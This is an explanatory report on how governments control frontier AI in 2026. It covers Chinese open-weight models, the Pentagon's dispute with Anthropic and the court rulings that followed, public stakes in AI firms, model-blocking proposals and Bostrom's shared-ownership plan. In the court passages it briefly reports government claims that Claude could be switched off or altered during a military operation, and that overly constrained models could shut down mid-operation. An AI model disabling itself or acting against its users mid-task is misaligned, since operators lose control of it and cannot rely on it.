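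Chinese developers have gained users in some of these gaps. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had a large share of chatbot use in Russia, Belarus and Cuba, and that Africans used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek's app is free, which matters in countries where few people can afford a monthly subscription. In the SlashData survey, developers in Greater China and the rest of East Asia were the most likely to use open models, at 89% in each region.

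Chinese models have also spread in the United States. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer-service agent, DoorDash sends some internal work to Kimi, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, retrained Qwen and runs it on its own systems. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. But a company that uses a Chinese model may not depend on it much. Airbnb says its AI work runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that American providers host the few Chinese ones it uses. Alibaba gains some influence over the tools American developers use, but it can't cut off a customer that already has the weights.

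### China's rules on foreign services

China's government controls which chatbots its public can use. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The company must also keep the service's answers within the country's limits on political content. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the national internet regulator can have it blocked, and China's network filters already block ChatGPT.

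American companies would therefore struggle to launch their usual products in China even if they wanted to. The rules are looser for businesses that use a model only internally, but the American firms' own bans still apply to Chinese businesses. Moonshot and DeepSeek have a large home market without the strongest foreign competitors, and can offer their weights to customers in almost every other country.

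Other governments have blocked Chinese services too. Italy's data-protection authority acted against DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over concerns about how it handled personal data. But that didn't stop Italian companies from running DeepSeek's weights themselves, so a government that objects to the model itself would have to ban its use.

### Washington's debate over Chinese models

In July 2026, after the launch of Kimi K3, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual property through distillation. In late August the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite protests from Nvidia and other technology companies (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

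Congress has since moved towards narrower limits on what the government buys. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals, neither of which had become law by mid-October.

| Proposal | Who it would bind | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| **China FIREWALL Act** | All federal agencies, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research | Using or buying Chinese models, or software that relies on them |
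| **Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill** | The Defense Department | Using or buying models from ten Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from theirs |

Both proposals could affect companies that never sell a Chinese model. If an American firm built its accounting software on Qwen, the first proposal could stop it from selling that software to any federal agency. Zhou expects a "chilling effect" on government contractors and regulated industries, which may avoid Chinese models in all their products rather than maintain separate versions.

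The defence bill would sometimes be hard to enforce. It counts a model as derived if a developer made it by adapting, compressing or merging a restricted model, or by training on a restricted model's outputs. Investigators might recognise adapted weights by comparing files, but they would often struggle to prove that a developer had trained on those outputs.

By 20 November, when Reuters published its story, the US government had still not restricted or punished the Chinese developers. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the milder step of requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage companies from relying on the models without angering industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the plan was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

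Kimi would still cost half as much as Opus under a disclosure rule, so companies that mainly care about cost might accept some bad publicity. The rule would probably matter more to a consumer brand such as Airbnb, which two congressional committee chairmen had already questioned about its use of Chinese AI. Such companies can now switch to an American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo or Meta's Muse Spark Open, though these are somewhat less capable.

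## Can governments control frontier AI without building it?

A government that never trains a frontier model can still tell companies what they may build and whom they may serve. It can do this in five main ways.

| Route | What the state could decide | What the firm would keep | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulation** | Which tests a model must pass, and whether the firm may train, sell or export it | Ownership, profits and its own plans within the rules | The June export order on Claude Fable 5 |
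| **Purchasing** | The terms on which public bodies buy | The right to refuse and sell to others | The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude |
| **Part ownership** | Whatever its votes or special rights allow | Daily management and most decisions | OpenAI's reported offer of a 5% stake |
| **Emergency powers** | What the firm must supply, and to whom first | Ownership, payment and the rest of its business | The Pentagon's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act |
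| **Full nationalisation** | Everything, including whether to sell the model at all | Nothing, though its owners would get compensation | Only calls for it |

In a single meeting in February 2026, the US government threatened to use both its purchasing and its emergency powers against Anthropic. The dispute that followed is the best test yet of how far a government can push a leading developer.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

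American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

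In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He never carried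 out the Defense Production Act threat, so no court has ruled on whether the law permits such an order.

The Pentagon's spending gave it little leverage over Anthropic. Their 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, about one day of the company's revenue at its latest rate. Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic was a far greater threat. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing, both hold Pentagon cloud contracts, so a literal reading of the ban would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

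Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged them in two courts, with opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| **Date of ruling** | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| **Law** | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Risk it covers** | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
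| **Result** | Anthropic won on nearly every claim | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |
| **Effect** | Blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment. The government had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation, but it later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin pointed to an email that a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, sent Anthropic the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a new contract. That was hard to reconcile with treating the company as a potential saboteur. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier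 it liked.

The appeals court read the law before it more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority considered the company's motives irrelevant. The majority reasoned that Anthropic couldn't change a copy of Claude that the Pentagon already had, but it would train the next version, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), it raised the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail.

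The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government's position, arguing that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. An army has good reason to worry about depending on a company for the next version of a model, but it would have the same worry about any closed developer. Anthropic was different because it refused to change its contract. If the appeals ruling stands, the government can treat such a refusal as a security risk, which gives it much more power than an ordinary customer has.

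The ruling may not stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government was also likely to appeal against its defeat in California (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

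The administration has been divided. Michael insisted in early September that the label still applied, but Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that officials were "not entirely aligned" on the company. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the same department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

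So far, the Pentagon has lost a supplier it valued and Anthropic has kept its two restrictions. The appeals court refused to suspend the narrower designation in April, and Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly while it was in force. A developer with enough other customers can afford to turn down even the American military. But the California court's injunction had protected Anthropic from the wider ban since March, so nobody knows how it would have fared if Amazon and Google had been forced to drop it.

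### Should the public own part of the AI companies?

While the courts considered that dispute, American politicians were debating public ownership as another means of control. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public should own half of each large AI company. A few days later, on 5 June 2026, Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

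Officials had reportedly already held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. On 10 June Trump said he would invite 12 to 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of the company. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes an estimate that the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion.

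The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it brings. When the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it got no seat on the board. That same year it got a "golden share" in US Steel, which is worth almost nothing financially but lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad. Half of OpenAI would be worth $426 billion at its March valuation, but a golden share could give the government a veto over new models for almost no money. A 5% stake with ordinary voting rights would mainly bring in money.

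In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes all these versions. He calls outright state ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He argues that under either, officials would end up deciding which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and that competition is a better way to find out what works. He prefers to share the wealth from AI through broad taxes and manage its risks through general regulation.

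His objection is much stronger against Sanders's 50% than against a passive 5%, but even a small stake creates a conflict of interest. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and a ban on Anthropic raised OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government's shares would gain about $4.3 billion. Officials might still have good security reasons for such a ban, but those reasons would be harder to believe.

Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks Trump is demanding a cut from the companies in return for not attacking them. The Financial Times described OpenAI's offer as an attempt to defuse political pressure, which is consistent with that view.

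Ackerman (2026) goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and arguing that it can't be left in the hands of "oligarchs". The US Constitution would require the government to pay the owners, and OpenAI alone would cost about as much as a year of American defence spending. The president would probably also need Congress's approval, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to seize steel mills during the Korean War without it. Nationalisation would give the government the chips and the model weights, but the researchers could resign.

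As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the government had taken a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, or that Congress was close to requiring one. By contrast, the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" in its AI contracts had been official policy since January.

### Who should be able to block a model?

Regulators can stop a company from releasing something dangerous without owning the company. People disagree about how much regulators should have to prove first.

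In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Ackerman, the bill would set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. A threshold for banning a model in advance wouldn't by itself excuse a company from responsibility for smaller harms, so Ackerman is unfair to describe it as permission for a model to kill up to 50 people. The word "imminent" seems a bigger problem, because the government would have to convince a judge before anyone had been hurt, using evidence held mostly by the company it wanted to stop.

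Amodei's outline for legislation the following month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would give the government a wider role.

| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|
| **What the government could block** | A model | Risky training |
| **Safeguard or trigger** | Proof to a court of an imminent catastrophic risk | Mandatory risk assessments and outside testing |
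| **Access to the company** | Evaluators would not need a licence | Evaluators would work inside the laboratories |
| **Delay** | None reported | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next |

Timing matters because a company can use a powerful model for its own research long before selling it. A government could prevent that if it controlled training, but control over release would come too late. The proposed wait applies only to using a model to build its successor, so it would slow research without necessarily delaying sales.

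David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. Anthropic can easily afford assessors and testing, while a new competitor might struggle to. But the plan targets frontier laboratories, and any company that can afford a frontier training run can probably afford the tests too.

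Neither proposal was law by early December, but some governments already have blocking powers. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though only in the EU market. The US government used export controls to have Fable 5 suspended in June, without needing a new law or a judge's prior approval. Unless Congress also limited those controls, officials who couldn't meet the court test in Anthropic's bill might use them again.

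### How Beijing directs private developers

China's government can achieve much of this informally. Developers need its approval to offer chatbots to the public, and it can influence them in several other ways.

The clearest example is DeepSeek. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after R1's success, officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on chips from China's Huawei instead of Nvidia's. Persistent technical problems delayed the model, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. In September, the newspaper reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

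The Chinese state also holds small stakes in technology companies. As with US Steel, the special rights attached to these stakes matter much more than their size. In 2021 a government-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A fund linked to the internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023.

Chinese companies also know that the authorities may punish them for causing annoyance. In November 2020 regulators halted a share sale worth more than $34 billion by Ant Group, a financial company affiliated with Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech less than two weeks earlier. Anthropic could sue the American government and win one of its two cases, but it is hard to imagine DeepSeek doing the same in China.

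These examples show that Beijing can influence which chips developers buy, who sits on their boards and when they can raise money, but not that officials design the models or decide which weights to publish. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia suggests that the government will give way when its instructions would delay a leading developer too long.

### Bostrom's plan for shared ownership

If a few companies are going to build the most powerful AI, people in other countries could at least own shares in them. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under the law of a host country, probably the United States, and sell shares to investors around the world. He considers this close to the existing system and offers it tentatively, as an option to compare with others.

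The host government could still ban unsafe products, halt development until the company met safety standards, and insist on vetting its staff. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could spread its data centres across several countries to make seizure harder. Rival governments could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. Bostrom hopes investors everywhere would then defend the company's property rights, and that a country with a share of the profits would be less tempted to join a dangerous race.

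He compares this plan with two better-known alternatives, a national programme like the Manhattan Project and an international body.

| | Open Global Investment | Manhattan-style project | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | Shareholders around the world | One government | Member governments |
| **Who could stop a dangerous model** | The host government or the company | The government that is building it | The members, under agreed rules |
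| **Main attraction** | Relies on companies and property law that already exist | Direct state control | Could represent the most people |
| **Main weakness** | Ownership depends on wealth | Leaves out everyone abroad | Slow to set up and hard to keep secure |

The surprising part of his argument is that a company owned by private investors might be less unequal than a project owned by the American public. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction s of the world's people share something equally and everyone else gets nothing, then:

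Gini = 1 − s

Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so even a project shared equally among all Americans would have a global Gini coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

But both figures are extremely high, and the comparison equates very different kinds of inequality. In an American project, the poorest American would own as much as the richest. Bostrom's plan would spread ownership over more countries, but most of it would go to the rich, since the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. He accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares on their behalf.

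Founders' power is a more serious problem. To show how a company could separate votes from profits, Bostrom imagines ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000 votes, some of which might go to founders. Suppose the founders own one special share and outside investors own 999 ordinary ones. The founders would have a majority of the votes (1,000 of 1,999) but only 0.1% of the profits. Bostrom says his numbers are illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely too. But his comparison of inequality depends on how widely they are spread, and in this example the Gini coefficient for control would be far worse than 0.96.

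The plan also needs a host government that keeps its promises. Bostrom would like to put those promises into laws and treaties, but a government that tried to cut a company off from its suppliers over two contract terms might not keep them in an emergency. Owning shares would not guarantee access to the technology either. In June 2026, a foreign investor in Anthropic would have kept a claim on the company's profits but lost the use of the company's best model. Bostrom expects that a host government might restrict sales abroad for security reasons, so a country that mainly wants to use AGI would need more than shares.

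### What governments lose when developers publish weights

Private firms can dominate the production of frontier AI while a government has the final say over its use. This is roughly the case in the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI decide what to build but officials can take a model off the market within hours. Most other governments have less control. Brazil, for example, could ban Claude within its borders but couldn't make Anthropic keep supplying it.

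All five routes to control work best when one company holds the weights, because no government can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Governments can still pressure the large hosts, since few people can run a model as big as Kimi K3 themselves, but they would have to find and persuade many hosts, some in countries that don't want to cooperate. They can also stop a developer in their own country from publishing its next model.

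Open-weight models also limit how long a ban on a closed model can work. If they trail closed models by about six months, the ban keeps the model's abilities from the public for only about that long. To make the ban last longer, the US government would need China to stop its developers from publishing their models, and China has its own reasons for letting them continue.

Open weights can also make a government more independent as a user, as Grogan argues. The Pentagon could run OpenAI's gpt-oss on its own machines, retrain it and use it for any lawful purpose without negotiating over each one. But the model would be weaker than Claude, and the Pentagon could not stop another army from doing the same.
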